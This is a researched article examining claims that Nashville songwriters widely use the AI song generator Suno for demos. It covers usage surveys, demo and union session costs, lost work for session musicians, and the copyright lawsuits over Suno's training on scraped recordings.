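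He responded by starting Soundbreak, an AI music platform, with some young technology workers in Nashville. WNXP's *AI music platform launched in Nashville puts songwriters in control* reports that songwriters license their style to the company, which offers an AI model of each one. In return, Griffin planned to give them a cut of paid subscriptions and part ownership of the songs people generate. About a dozen writers had signed up before the launch in February 2026, and more have joined since.

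One of them is Jaren Johnston, who has written hits for Tim McGraw and Keith Urban. A reporter asked Johnston's model for a song about wearing brightly coloured sneakers on a cold day, and it produced two versions of "Hot Kicks". Both were more pensive than the title suggests, which Griffin thought was typical of Johnston. Johnston was delighted. The real writers can listen to what users make and mark the songs they like as "artist approved".

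Soundbreak shows that some established songwriters will publicly put their names to AI if they are asked first and offered a share. It is weak evidence of how they usually work, because the company expects most users to be fans who want something like the experience of writing with a favourite artist. It also involves only a dozen or so writers, in a city with hundreds of sessions a day.

The WNXP report's author had kept hearing that songwriters were using AI to change the voices on their demos, but couldn't get anybody to go on the record about what writers, producers and performers were doing in private. Soundbreak's press release stood out partly because it came from people who were willing to talk.

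### Writing, demos and finished records

"Using AI" can mean asking a chatbot for a second verse, turning a voice memo into a demo, or releasing a recording that Suno made. The evidence is much stronger for some of these uses than for others.

The evidence that Nashville musicians use Suno is strongest for demos, where songwriters, a publisher, a manager and singers all describe its use. Harding found that writers generally still wrote the words and melody themselves. But Kalen Nash, an independent songwriter, has used Suno to turn diary entries into full songs. The producer Jacob Durrett can also give it a half-finished guitar idea and get back several possible melodies, though he values it more for speed than for creativity.

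Making a demo can also change the composition. The songwriter from the pitch night uploaded a finished song to Suno and got back a version with a minor chord in the bridge and a final chorus that jumped up an octave. Both ideas seemed better than the original. Cases like this will be hard to count in surveys that cover only writing or only demos.

There is much less evidence that Nashville professionals release Suno's audio. Nichols made a new recording, and Chesney wanted his band to copy the sound he liked. The pitch-night songwriter kept Suno's backing track but replaced the vocals. AI-generated songs have reached a country sales chart, but Harding dismisses that chart as an easily gamed leftover from before streaming, and thinks the important change is happening in writing rooms.

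Musicians also have a commercial reason to use AI only for demos. Grayson Sanders runs Chordal, a company that helps license music for uses such as advertising. He told American Songwriter that many large buyers won't accept generative AI in a final recording, although they may allow it in a demo. Sellers usually have to declare that they haven't used any, which buyers find hard to check.

### Surveys of musicians

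The surveys that several companies ran in late 2025 and early 2026 don't settle the argument. None gives a figure for Nashville, and most of the companies recruited respondents from their own customers.

The most detailed survey is *Tools, Not Tricks* (2026), by Moises, which makes an app that separates a recording into its parts, and Water & Music, a research company. They asked 1,525 musicians whether they had used AI for music in the previous 12 months, and those who said yes picked the tasks they had used it for. About 80% of the sample came through Moises's users and followers. Country was among the ten most common genres.

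LANDR, which sells an AI program for mastering (the last stage of preparing a recording for release), surveyed its own community for *How Musicians Really Use AI* (2025). Tracklib, which sells access to recordings that producers can sample, surveyed producers around the world for *Global study reveals music producers are rejecting AI* (2025). The magazine *Sound On Sound* ran another survey for the audio company Sonarworks, and more than 70% of the respondents were professionals with over ten years' experience. Inglis summarises that survey in *AI & Music Tech In 2026*.

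| Survey | Sample | Use any AI for music | Use song generators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moises and Water & Music | 1,525 musicians | 67% in the past year | 24% of AI users, or about 16% of everyone |
| LANDR | 1,241 music makers | 87% | 29% |
| Tracklib | 1,734 producers | 32% | 6% |
| Inglis | Almost 1,200 music creators | About 20% regularly, and about half occasionally or as an experiment | No separate figure |

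The figures for song generators range from 6% to 29%, even though the companies collected or published them within a few months of each other. The questions and the respondents differed. LANDR's users have already chosen a company known for AI, while Tracklib's business depends on producers who want recordings by people. Both results may be accurate for the musicians who took part, but averaging them wouldn't show how many Nashville songwriters use song generators.

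The surveys are more useful for comparing tasks. In the Moises sample, 40% of AI users had made backing tracks with it and 22% had written or edited lyrics, or about 27% and 15% of all 1,525 musicians. Harding found the same order in Nashville, with accompaniment more common than lyrics. The most common task by far was separating recordings into their parts, which 71% of AI users had done, as you would expect from people who use an app designed for it.

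Even this survey may have missed the use that Bridges described. Its option for generating songs was "full song generation from text prompt". A writer who uploads a voice memo and gets a full recording back might tick that option, the one for backing tracks, or both. So 16% isn't a reliable estimate of how many people make demos this way, even within the sample.

In the Moises survey, 78% of professionals had used AI, compared with 60% of hobbyists. A similar gap in Nashville would make heavy use among working songwriters more plausible. All of these surveys are getting old. The ones with known dates finished before 2026, when Harding's sources thought use was still accelerating, and Suno has replaced its models since then.

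A larger survey by PRS for Music, which collects royalties for songwriters in the UK, found that 79% of the more than 2,630 members who responded were worried about competition from AI-generated music (Moore, 2026, *Four in five creators worried about AI-generated music competing with human-created music*). We can't infer from this how many of them use AI, because plenty of people use a tool that worries them.

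### Why everyone can seem to be using it

Anderson's description and the survey figures are closer than they look, because Nashville songwriters work in groups. If 30% of writers used Suno for demos at every session they attended, and each session had three writers chosen at random, the chance that none of the three used it would be 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. Suno would then be used in roughly 66% of sessions, even though 70% of writers never used it themselves.

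A writer who avoids Suno but has five sessions a week, each with two new co-writers, would work with ten people a week. The chance that none of them uses Suno is 0.7 to the tenth power, a little under 3%. This writer would see it in use almost every week and could honestly call it ubiquitous.

The 30% is invented, and real writers don't choose their partners at random. People who like Suno probably work together more often than chance would predict, and so do people who hate it. Everyone in some circles would then seem to use it, and almost no one in others, which could be why Eastwood and Anderson had such different experiences. McFarland was careful to talk only about the circles he works with, while Bridges spoke about the whole city.

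Another, less innocent reason to exaggerate is that someone who uses a disputed tool may find it comforting to think everybody else does. Nichols wasn't a neutral observer, since he made his accusation while explaining that his own new single had started as a Suno demo. He may still be right, and he has surely met more country singers than most reporters have.

Use also looks rarer than it is because audiences are growing less comfortable with AI in music, which gives musicians a reason to keep quiet about it. The research company Luminate found that people's overall interest in AI music fell from −13% in May 2025 to −20% in November, according to Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026). One reader of Saving Country Music thanked Nichols for his candour, then promised never to listen to "Say La V" or any new song of his again.

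Only 6% of the musicians and producers in the *Sound On Sound* survey said they would prefer to conceal their use of AI. However, Inglis groups the people who favour full openness with those who would admit to it only if asked. The second group aren't lying, but they would still look like people who don't use AI to a fan, and perhaps to a co-writer.

*AI music has become 'the Ozempic of the industry'* (Walshe, 2026), published in the Irish Times in October, has this problem. According to the headline, everyone is using Suno, but according to the summary underneath, it's impossible to know who is. Both can feel true to somebody inside the music business, but we can't be sure that everyone uses Suno if nobody can tell who does.

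### A version that holds up

Bridges could safely have said that a lot of Nashville songwriters now make their demos with Suno. The people who say so include users, non-users and a musician who regrets the change, and they describe specific songs and sessions. More than half of the writers who regularly pitch to country stars may well make demos this way, but that is a guess the surveys can't confirm.

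The claim is weaker for people outside that group. Nashville's "guys" also include session players and engineers, whose work on demos Suno replaces, and singers who may only hear the result. There is some evidence that songwriters take melodies, chords or words from AI, but not enough to call it normal. There is even less evidence that established country acts release recordings made by Suno.

A publisher could get a much better answer fairly cheaply by asking the writers of every demo it received in a month, in confidence, how they had made it. That would give the share of songs made with Suno, which is likely to be higher than the share of songwriters who use it, because only one writer in a session needs a subscription.

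## Does it replace a $10,000 studio session?

Suno can do most of what a demo session does, but few songwriters in Nashville were paying $10,000 for a demo. They usually paid about $500 to $1,000. Ten thousand dollars is a reasonable price for a finished recording or for a year of a busy writer's demos, and Suno is a much better substitute for the demos than for the finished recording. Bridges was closer to the truth when he said "for nothing", since the plan a working songwriter needs costs about $100 a year.

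### What the money buys

AFM Local 257, the Nashville branch of the American Federation of Musicians, publishes the minimum pay per player for a three-hour session. A demo pays $170. A master, a recording finished for commercial release, pays $488.29, and the session leader gets double. Employers also pay 14.09% of wages into a pension fund and $30 per player towards health and welfare, or $25 for a second session on the same day.

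For a band of five, the minimum comes to:

- Demo: 5 × $170 × 1.1409 + 5 × $30 ≈ $1,120
- Master: 6 × $488.29 × 1.1409 + 5 × $30 ≈ $3,490

The figure of six in the master calculation includes the leader twice. The demo calculation leaves out any extra pay for a leader. The master rate is from February 2025 and may have risen since.

A full day of two sessions at the master rate would cost about $6,960 for the band. That leaves around $3,000 of Bridges's $10,000 for the studio, engineer, singer and mixing. Studios set their own prices. Singers have a separate union, SAG-AFTRA, whose 2026 minimum for a soloist on a sound recording is $316 per hour or per side (roughly, a song), whichever comes to more.

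So $10,000 is a believable price for a day with a good band, which might produce one song done carefully or several done quickly. That isn't extravagant. The union has a lower rate for albums of up to 12 songs that cost less than $99,000 to record, so a 12-song album could cost almost $8,250 a song and still count as "low budget".

Demos cost much less than $10,000. A professional demo from a track maker costs $500 to $1,000, according to Digitpatrox. In WYSU's *Northeast Ohio musicians grapple with pros and cons of AI* (2026), Michael McFarland puts a full studio demo at $400 to $800.

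| What the songwriter pays for | Price | What $10,000 buys |
|---|---|---|
| A track maker's demo | $500 to $1,000 | 10 to 20 demos |
| A studio demo at McFarland's prices | $400 to $800 | 12 to 25 demos |
| Five union players for three hours, demo rate | About $1,120 | 8 sessions, with about $1,000 left for everything else |
| Five union players for three hours, master rate | About $3,490 | 2 sessions, with about $3,000 left for everything else |

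McFarland's price covered one person at a studio who played the guitars, recorded the vocals, programmed the drums and arranged the song. So before Suno existed, many demos were already made without most of a band.

Bridges has made several albums, so he may have been thinking of what it costs to make a record. The comparison might be fair for his purposes, since a Suno file may be all he needs to hear his song with a band and play it for Theo Von. But country stars who like a Suno demo still tend to hire musicians and record the song again, as Joe Nichols did with "Say La V".

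### How close is Suno to free?

When Bridges spoke, Suno's free plan gave users 50 credits a day, enough for ten songs, but didn't allow commercial use. The Pro plan, which does, cost $96 a year ($8 a month), and Premier cost $288 a year ($24 a month). Paying monthly costs more. Toolradar (2026), a site that tracks software prices, confirmed monthly prices of $10 for Pro and $30 for Premier on November 21.

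An amateur can therefore do this for free, as Bridges said. The free plan is a poor choice for a songwriter who pitches to publishers, because they are trying to make money from the result, even setting aside the harder questions about who owns the audio.

The subscription price also leaves out the writer's time. The part-time songwriter in RealClearBooks uploaded a rough demo and asked for a dark, soulful country cover. One early version had a singer good enough for the radio, but a hideous drum sound came in on the second verse. Others had discordant moments or went emotionally flat. After many attempts, the songwriter kept two versions and combined their instrumental parts at home. A recording that polished would once have taken thousands of dollars and a couple of days with a producer, session musicians and engineers.

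Suno replaced the musicians in that case, but the songwriter did much of the producer's job, unpaid. If each song took an hour of choosing and editing, 200 songs would take five 40-hour weeks. Many demos need less time, and a session with a band takes up the songwriter's time too, but making demos with Suno still takes some work.

### Maggie Reaves's 200 songs

Maggie Reaves, the songwriter whose publisher was pleased with her one-day Suno demo, writes about 200 songs a year. She used to save up for demos that cost $500 each. According to Digitpatrox, she now pays $96 a year for almost unlimited attempts.

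- Every song the old way: 200 × $500 = $100,000 a year
- Every song with Suno: $96 ÷ 200 = $0.48 each

The article puts the old cost at "tens of thousands of dollars", which is lower than its figures imply. The 48-cent figure still roughly holds under Suno's new limits. A Pro subscriber can download 20 songs a month, or 240 a year, so Reaves could download one version of every song with a few to spare, but not three versions of each to compare.

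Reaves never paid the $100,000. People who have to save up for demos choose which songs deserve one. If she had picked one song in ten, she would have spent 20 × $500, or $10,000 a year, the same as Bridges's figure. If she had picked five songs, she would have spent $2,500. Suno is cheaper in either case, because a single $500 demo costs as much as five years of Pro. But a songwriter probably saves a few thousand dollars a year, and $10,000 would be on the high side.

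The products differ too. Reaves says about 70% of what Suno gives her is good enough to play in the car, where traffic noise hides the flaws, and to show an artist how the finished song would go. That's fine for a demo, but the buyer of a union demo can also pay to release it. AFM Local 257 charges $100 a player, plus $25 for health and welfare, to convert a demo into a small release. If the release reaches 10,000 copies, the players receive another payment that brings them up to the master rate. Replacing them with Suno therefore also removes the modest stake they had in the demo's success.

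Who saves money also depends on who paid before. If a writer's publisher used to cover her demos and she now buys her own subscription, she is $96 worse off and the publisher keeps the savings.

For a few writers, Suno may save more than $500 a song. The Decoder's *Insiders liken AI to "the Ozempic of the music industry"* quotes Michelle Lewis, who has written for Cher, on why songwriters privately like these tools. She says "you don't have to split your copyright" or pay a producer. Someone who builds the track during a writing session may get a share of the song, and on a hit that share could be worth far more than any demo fee.

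None of this helps if the publisher won't listen. McFarland told WYSU that the publishers he pitches to are "incredibly wary" of anything that might involve AI, because they can't tell who created what. Some want to go back to a plain recording of a voice with a guitar or piano, as proof that people wrote the song. Reaves's publisher obviously feels differently. A plain recording was always the cheapest demo, and a writer can make one on a phone without a subscription.

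### Who used to get the money?

The money went to session players, demo singers, track makers, engineers and the owners of small studios. According to Digitpatrox, most people in Nashville have several jobs in music, so a writer who saves $500 on a demo may also lose a $500 booking as a track maker.

Ian Fitchuk, the producer who avoids Suno, remembers musicians who made six figures from demo rates alone. At today's $170 a session, a player would need about 590 sessions to earn $100,000. With two weeks off a year, that is nearly 12 sessions a week, or about 35 hours of playing. That's possible only in a city where songwriters and publishers order a great many demos.

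Fitchuk said there "used to be" such a world, and Trannie Anderson called AI "the final nail in the coffin" of the demo studio system. Both descriptions suggest the business was already in trouble. Its loss would also affect people who never played on demos for a living, because the musicians who make hit records need somewhere to learn, and AFM Local 257 describes demos as a training ground for players and producers.

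Demo singers are especially at risk, because their job is to show how a song could sound in a better voice than the writer's. In The Decoder, Lauren Christy, who has written for Avril Lavigne and Britney Spears, recalled a singer's reaction to an AI demo: "I hate this robot. She's singing it better than I am."

Suno has been open about replacing paid work. Scientific American's *AI music is booming, and the player piano saw it coming* quotes its marketing for Suno Studio, which promises to eliminate "the need to hire session musicians for missing parts". The Nashville union created a rate for adding such parts, at least $100 a song, as more musicians began recording at home and sending their parts over the internet. So Suno is also competing for the session work that moved online.

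### Has anyone measured the loss?

Nobody seems to have published a count of demo sessions or studio bookings in Nashville before and after Suno. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is individual accounts and one survey that asked about income.

McFarland used to earn money as a studio musician. He told WYSU in February 2026 that he hadn't had a project in six months, and that AI was hurting producers and demo vocalists as well. The timing fits Suno's rapid spread among Nashville professionals in the second half of 2025, but he is one musician, based in Cleveland, and six bad months can have many causes. The producer A.B. Eastwood told Nashville Scene that mastering engineers and others who work on recordings after the session were already getting less work. The Decoder, summarising a Rolling Stone investigation, reports fewer bookings for studio assistants and for musicians who play on demos.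 Planet Money's *The grueling fight over who profits from AI music* (2026) also describes AI as already taking income from musicians. Neither gives figures for these losses.

The survey by Moises and Water & Music points the other way. Among musicians who earn money from music, about 26% said AI had increased their income, 56% said it had made no difference, and fewer than 4% said it had decreased their income. Moises puts this group at 983 people, so fewer than 40 reported a loss.

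This is weak evidence that session musicians are doing fine. Most of the sample came from people who use or follow Moises, and a guitarist who has lost work to AI is less likely than most people to do either. Anyone who had already given up music for another job would also be missing. Respondents reported their own impressions and didn't provide financial records.

Studios and session musicians may be losing income. In the same survey, 19.7% of the 1,021 people who used AI said it had reduced what they spent on studio time or session musicians. That is about 200 people, five times as many as reported lower income. Both results could be accurate if the people who lost the bookings weren't in the sample, or if each lost too little to notice. The researchers asked only whether respondents had cut these costs, not how much, so the total could be large or trivial.

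Even a clear fall in bookings wouldn't prove that Suno caused it. *The Great Purge of the American Blue Collar Musician*, published by Saving Country Music in September 2026, says Nashville lost 80% of its full-time songwriters between 2000 and 2010. It attributes that loss to streaming and publishers' growing preference for a small group of writers, among other things. It mainly blames the current squeeze on working musicians on fuel prices, flat fees and weaker demand for concerts. The article is mostly about touring and acknowledges having no statistics yet, but a session player who also tours would face all of these pressures at once.

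AFM Local 257 could probably answer much of this question from its own files. The union requires a signed contract for each demo session, and employers make a pension contribution based on the wages. Someone could count the demo contracts for each year since 2022 and compare them with contracts for masters. A collapse in demos while masters held steady would suggest that Suno was the cause, while a fall in both would more likely reflect a general slump. The count would miss non-union track makers working at home, who may have lost the most.

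Forecasts are easier to find than measurements. UNESCO expects generative AI to cause significant income losses for artists by 2028, according to UN News' *Artists face steep income decline due to AI, UNESCO finds* (2026). Lili McGrady, who co-founded the certification company Humanable, told Nashville Scene that at least 24% of human creators' royalties would be gone within two years, a loss of more than $5 billion a year. She has a commercial interest in the subject, and her forecast includes losses from streaming fraud as well as AI music. Demo players earn most of their income from session fees, which could fall much faster or slower than royalties.

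### Demos nobody would have paid for

A defender of Suno could reply, with good reason, that most of these demos would never have existed otherwise, so no musician lost anything when Suno made them. Reaves couldn't have afforded 200 demos a year. The songwriter in RealClearBooks worked out what a polished recording would have cost, but someone with a day job might well have pitched the rough version instead of paying for one.

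Suno's size also supports the reply. Planet Money reports that the company had passed two million paid subscribers by February 2026. If each had previously bought one $500 demo a year, together they would have been spending a billion dollars annually. Most of them surely weren't spending that much, and many are hobbyists who had never been in a studio.

A Suno song sometimes leads to work for a musician. Chrishonna Greene, a therapist in Virginia, could hear a theme song for her podcast in her head but couldn't play it. She made a version with Suno, then asked Eriq Troi, a composer in Akron, to recreate it with live instruments. Troi is her cousin, so this may have been a favour. Musicians also recorded the piece that Samuel Smith had demoed with AI.

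But the reply doesn't cover the demos that people did pay for. Patrick Irwin's co-writer used Suno in place of a studio or a track maker. Reaves saw at once that it could replace the $500 demos she was buying. Suppose she had been ordering 20 a year from the same track maker and now makes all 200 with Suno. Then 180 of them, or 90%, replaced no paid work, but the track maker has still lost all 20 bookings, worth $10,000 a year.

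## Whose music was Suno trained on, and who owns what it makes?

Bridges called AI "an amalgamation of all our wisdom, our soul, our things". "All" only slightly exaggerates what went into the version of Suno he had in June 2026. Suno has admitted in court that it trained its earlier models on tens of millions of recordings, including audio it took from YouTube. The record companies say they never gave permission, and no US court has yet decided whether Suno needed it. Who owns the songs Suno makes is a partly separate question. If Bridges supplied the melody and words of the song he played, he probably owns those, but probably nobody owns most of what Suno added.

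### What went into the models

Suno was vague about its training data for as long as it could be. In 2023 a co-founder described it as a "mix of proprietary and public data", and when the record companies asked directly, Suno replied that the information was confidential. Universal and Sony quote both answers in UMG Recordings' *First Amended Complaint* (2026). They also quote an early investor, Antonio Rodriguez, who said he probably wouldn't have invested if Suno had started with label deals, because he thought the company had to make the product "without the constraints".

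The lawsuit forced Suno to be more specific. In August 2024 it told the court that it had trained on "essentially all music files of reasonable quality" that anyone could reach online. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno admits it obtained YouTube audio to train its AI* reports that on September 1, 2026, Suno also admitted it had downloaded audio from YouTube with a free tool called YT-DLP. YouTube probably wasn't the only source. Engadget's *Suno trained its v6 AI music models* mentions a 2026 leak that also pointed to Deezer and other platforms, and to podcasts as well as music.

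Nobody has published the full list. But if Suno really took nearly everything of reasonable quality, Bridges's own albums were probably in there.

Before the record companies could inspect the training data, they had to guess at it from Suno's songs. They gave Suno the lyrics of "Johnny B. Goode" and a description of fifties rock and roll, and got 29 songs that they say resemble Chuck Berry's record. One has the same melodic shape on "go Johnny, go, go". This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the lyrics set much of the rhythm and the testers chose the prompts to get a match. A better example is a Suno song that opened with CashMoneyAP's "producer tag", a short sound he puts on his records as a signature, though the prompt hadn't mentioned him. It's hard to see where the tag came from if not from his records.

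Suno denies that such similarities show what it trained on. The argument matters less than it did in 2024, because Suno has now admitted to training on tens of millions of recordings.

### Ripping songs from YouTube

Every YouTube video has a page address that viewers can see and a hidden address for the file itself. YouTube scrambles the hidden address with a "rolling cipher", an algorithm that it changes from time to time. Tools like YT-DLP can unscramble the address and save the file, a practice called stream ripping.

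Section 1201(a) of the US Copyright Act forbids anyone to get around a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. Universal and Sony say Suno did that. Suno answers that the section covers locks on access, not locks on copying. Suno has a point, since anyone can play a YouTube video for free, and it seems odd to say that a person listening to a song lacks access to it. The record companies reply that YouTube gives listeners access to a stream, not the file.

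Judge F. Dennis Saylor IV, who is hearing the case in Boston, let the record companies add this claim in August 2026, but he hasn't decided that they are right. Suno also argues that the companies lack standing because the circumvention, if it happened, didn't injure them.

The record companies say fair use is no defence to this claim. If they are right, Suno could win the argument about training and still lose over how it got the files. Complete Music Update's *Universal and Sony file amended Suno lawsuit* (2026) suggests that the ripping allegations may also make the fair use defence easier to beat. Suno's lawyers have called the claim "a gambit" to get around fair use.

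Suno's own current terms of service ban users from stream ripping songs from the program.

### The fair use argument

Universal, Sony and Warner sued Suno in June 2024. Warner has since settled. Universal and Sony still accuse Suno of copying recordings made since 1972, copying older recordings (which a separate part of the law protects), and bypassing YouTube's cipher.

The record companies don't claim that the songs Suno generates infringe their copyrights, despite their work on "Johnny B. Goode". This is probably because US copyright in a sound recording covers only the recorded sounds. A new performance that imitates the recording isn't a copy of it, however close it comes. So the companies concentrate on the copies Suno made to train its models.

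Fair use allows some copying without permission. A judge weighs four factors:

1. The purpose of the use, including whether it is commercial. The record companies say Suno copied music in order to sell competing music.
2. The nature of the original. Songs are creative works, which copyright protects more strongly than factual ones.
3. How much the user copied. Suno copied whole recordings.
4. The effect on the market for the original, including the market for licences.

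Suno's best argument is about the first factor. Suno says the copying took place in a "back-end technological process, invisible to the public" and that the purpose was to create a new product. Nobody used Suno's training copy of a Chuck Berry record instead of buying the record. Federal judge William Alsup accepted similar reasoning in June 2025 in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a case about books and chatbots. Fortune (2026) quotes his opinion that training a language model on books to generate new text was "quintessentially transformative". He compared the models to a reader who wants to become a writer. But he didn't excuse the pirated copies that Anthropic had kept in a permanent library, and Anthropic then paid $1.5 billion to settle.

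The record companies' best argument is that Suno's songs serve the same purpose as the recordings it learned from. In a 2023 case about Andy Warhol's portrait of Prince, the Supreme Court held that a use with much the same purpose as the original is more likely to replace it, and so less likely to be fair. A chatbot trained on novels can also write emails and computer code, but Suno's music models make only music. The companies can also cite a February 2025 ruling by Judge Stephanos Bibas, though it does not bind Saylor. Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training* explains that Bibas rejected a fair use defence for AI training, the first US court to reach a conclusion on the question. The defendant, Ross Intelligence, had used Thomson Reuters's material to build a rival legal research service.

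Suno's recent licences may hurt its defence, because it has now paid Warner and others for music to train on, which makes it harder to argue that no market for such licences exists. Suno could reply that this argument is circular, because a company may buy a licence to avoid a lawsuit even if it thinks the law doesn't require one.

The kind of use Bridges described helps Suno's case a little. A demo sent to a publisher competes with session musicians and track makers, who mostly don't own the recordings in the lawsuit, rather than competing for listeners with a Chuck Berry record. Songs that users put on streaming services are a bigger problem for Suno, and the record companies cite a Deezer report that AI tracks made up more than half of its new daily uploads in July 2026.

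The record companies probably have a better case on fair use than the authors had against Anthropic, because Suno competes much more directly with the originals. But a judge who thinks of training as learning could easily rule for Suno.

### How much money is at stake?

The record companies didn't ask for $500 million, though Kaloi describes Warner's lawsuit as a "$500 million" case. UMG Recordings' *Complaint* (2024) gives that number as an estimate of what Suno was worth after raising $125 million. Another figure in circulation, $1.5 billion, probably comes from Anthropic's settlement with authors, which Music Business Worldwide linked to the record companies' decision to pursue stream ripping.

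The companies asked for up to $150,000 per recording, the most the law allows for deliberate infringement. The total depends on how many recordings they can include. Insurance Journal (2024) counted 662 songs in the original suit. The number is now 560, presumably because Warner withdrew its recordings.

In 2026 Universal and Sony tried to add 61,026 more, which they had found by examining Suno's training data. Saylor refused but suggested that they could file a related case. They did so on September 18, as PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026) explains. (PayAuthors is a site that follows copyright cases against AI companies.)

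| Lawsuit | Recordings | At $150,000 each | At $200 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024, with Warner | 662 | $99.3 million | $132,400 |
| June 2024, without Warner | 560 | $84 million | $112,000 |
| September 2026 | 60,202 | About $9.03 billion | About $12 million |

The $200 column uses the amount Suno says a court could reduce the damages to if the infringement was innocent. Innocence may be hard to prove because one of Suno's investors has said that he saw lawsuits from music labels as "the risk we had to underwrite". The companies also want up to $2,500 for every act of circumvention, which would add $1.4 million for 560 recordings or about $150 million for 60,202, assuming one act per recording.

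Suno could survive losing $84 million, since it had just raised $400 million when Bridges spoke to Von. The maximum award of $9 billion, however, is more than the $5.4 billion at which investors valued the company. A court could award far less, but Suno would have to take the risk of the maximum into account when negotiating.

### Where the case stands

In PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026), Suno takes much the same position as in the older case. It admits using YouTube audio, denies that this was illegal, and pleads fair use. It also accuses the record companies of misusing their copyrights to extend a monopoly over music.

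On October 30 Suno asked Saylor to pause the September suit until he rules on fair use in the older one, according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026). He may well agree, because he said in August that a parallel case could wait. On the same day he changed the schedule of the older case, so the first expert reports are now due on January 28, 2027, and the motions that could decide the case without a trial are due on June 22. A ruling on fair use is therefore unlikely before the second half of 2027. In June 2026, Tech Times' *Musicians Sue Warner and Universal Over AI Settlement Money* (2026) still said a ruling was expected that summer.

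### What Warner gave Suno

Warner settled in November 2025 and licensed some of its music to Suno. It also sold Suno the concert listings service Songkick. In exchange, Suno agreed to replace its models with licensed ones and to restrict downloads, according to Barchart's *Warner Music Group and Suno Forge Groundbreaking Partnership*.

The companies haven't published the financial terms. Suno's chief product officer, Jack Brody, said that Suno would give part of its revenue to its partners from the launch of the v6 models in September 2026, and that the partners would decide how to distribute it. Warner's chief executive has promised artists and songwriters part of the money from Suno's two million subscribers, according to Axios' *Warner Music CEO says "creation-based" revenue for artists and songwriters* (2026), but he didn't promise them a particular share.

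Warner's artists can opt in to some uses of their work, but this doesn't seem to include training. Brody said that Warner had "figured out which music to hand over", in Music Business Worldwide's *Suno launches v6 AI music models*. Artists can choose whether to take part in products built around them, such as letting fans remix their songs. Suno calls these products "phase two", and they were still in development when v6 came out. A Warner singer's recordings may therefore have helped to train v6 without anyone asking them personally.

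Musicians who play on other people's records have even less control. In June 2026 the American Federation of Musicians, the union whose Nashville branch sets the demo rates, sued Warner and Universal over the money from their AI settlements. Session players could lose demo work to Suno and also not be paid for the recordings used to train it.

Other companies followed Warner. BMG signed a deal on August 12, 2026, which also settled any claim over Suno's past use of its music. Believe, which owns the distributor TuneCore, joined on September 8. Believe had refused to distribute Suno songs since April, but it now accepts those made with the new models, according to Music Week's *Suno rolls out new generation of AI music models*. Believe's artists have to consent before their music is included.

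The most obvious changes for users were the new models and the limits on downloads. In November 2025 Suno planned to stop free users from downloading songs, but it later allowed them seven in total.

### Is v6 clean?

Suno says it trained v6 from scratch on licensed music and "user data", and used nothing from Universal or Sony. It uses "user data" to mean people's preferences. Each request produces two songs, and Suno records signs of which one the user liked better.

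Universal and Sony don't accept that this solves the problem, and say Suno found a roundabout way to train v6 on unlicensed music, as Campbell (2026) reports in *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright*. One possible route is through user preferences. Brody told Axios, in *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026), that the company had carried over technical and preference learnings from its earlier models. Users formed those preferences by listening to songs from models trained on scraped recordings. It would be a stretch to call a list of likes and dislikes a copy of anyone's record, but Suno wouldn't have had that list without the old models.

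The song Bridges played came from a model trained on the scraped recordings, because he made it before v6 existed.

### Universal and Sony hold out

Universal and Sony are the two large record companies that haven't settled with Suno. Universal is open to licensing AI music, and settled with Suno's rival Udio in October 2025 on terms that keep AI songs inside Udio's platform, where users can play but not download them. Suno has rejected that model, and its chief music officer, Paul Sinclair, argued for "open studios, not walled gardens".

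This disagreement matters a lot in Nashville, where a songwriter has to download a demo from Suno to send it to a publisher. If Suno accepted all of Universal's terms, fans could still play with the songs, but the use Bridges described would mostly disappear.

### Songwriters and the Munich ruling

Suno has already lost a big case in Germany. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, sued it in January 2025 over six songs, including "Atemlos durch die Nacht". Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026) explains that the case was about the compositions, not the recordings. This gave GEMA an advantage over the American record companies, because a new performance of a tune can infringe the tune's copyright.

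According to the law firm CMS, Suno argued that its model contains only mathematical patterns and that the songs GEMA complained about came mainly from GEMA's own prompts. Suno also relied on US fair use and on German exceptions for data mining. On July 31, 2026, the Munich court ruled largely in GEMA's favour and found that the model had memorised music. The argument about patterns was never very convincing, since an MP3 can store a song even though it is only a list of numbers.

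The court also found that Suno had obtained its training data illegally, by methods such as stream ripping. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the judges applied German copyright law to training that had taken place in the United States. Courts in other countries may not go that far. The same court had ruled against OpenAI in a similar case in November 2025, and that decision is under appeal.

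The Danish society Koda also sued in Copenhagen in November 2025, and its Canadian counterpart, SOCAN, filed a claim in Canada's Federal Court on September 2, 2026.

In the US, the publisher Round Hill Music sued Suno and Bright Data, a data-scraping company, in August. Round Hill says the damages could reach $1 billion or more and that it doesn't plan to settle. Groups that own the rights to Elvis Presley's and Eminem's music filed suits in November, as Chen (2026) reports in *Suno AI music generator sued again for copyright infringement*.

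Independent musicians have also sued Suno. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Justice v. Suno* (2026), Suno tried to get their stream-ripping claim thrown out, arguing that the cipher doesn't control access. The judge disagreed and let the claim proceed, adopting the reasoning from Universal and Sony's case. The musicians still have to prove what they allege.

### Can Suno use a musician's name?

The singer-songwriter Jason Isbell, David Lowery and two other artists sued Suno on September 1, 2026, accusing it of exploiting their names and identities. They sued under state right-of-publicity laws, which let people control the commercial use of their identities, rather than under copyright law. A musician can bring this kind of claim even if a record company owns all their recordings.

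The Chicks and 15 other artists joined the class action against Suno on November 24. They say Suno's v6 still responds to their names, according to *16 Artists Join Suno Class Action As Judge Denies Dismissal* (Houghton, 2026). Asking for Franz Nicolay produced folk-punk with an accordion, and asking for the late salsa bandleader Willie Colón produced trombones and a lyric with his name in it. Suno says it turns artists' names into general descriptions of their music, which could explain the trombones but not why Colón's name appears in the lyric.

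Judge Angel Kelley denied Suno's motion to dismiss because the musicians had replaced the complaint it was aimed at. Suno can still move to dismiss the new complaint, so Houghton's headline makes the decision sound like more of a victory for the musicians than it was.

### Who owns the song Bridges played?

US copyright protects only what human beings create. In March 2025 a federal appeals court applied this rule in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* and upheld the Copyright Office's refusal to register a picture that the computer scientist Stephen Thaler had credited solely to his machine. Bridges's song is a harder case because a person and a program both contributed to it.

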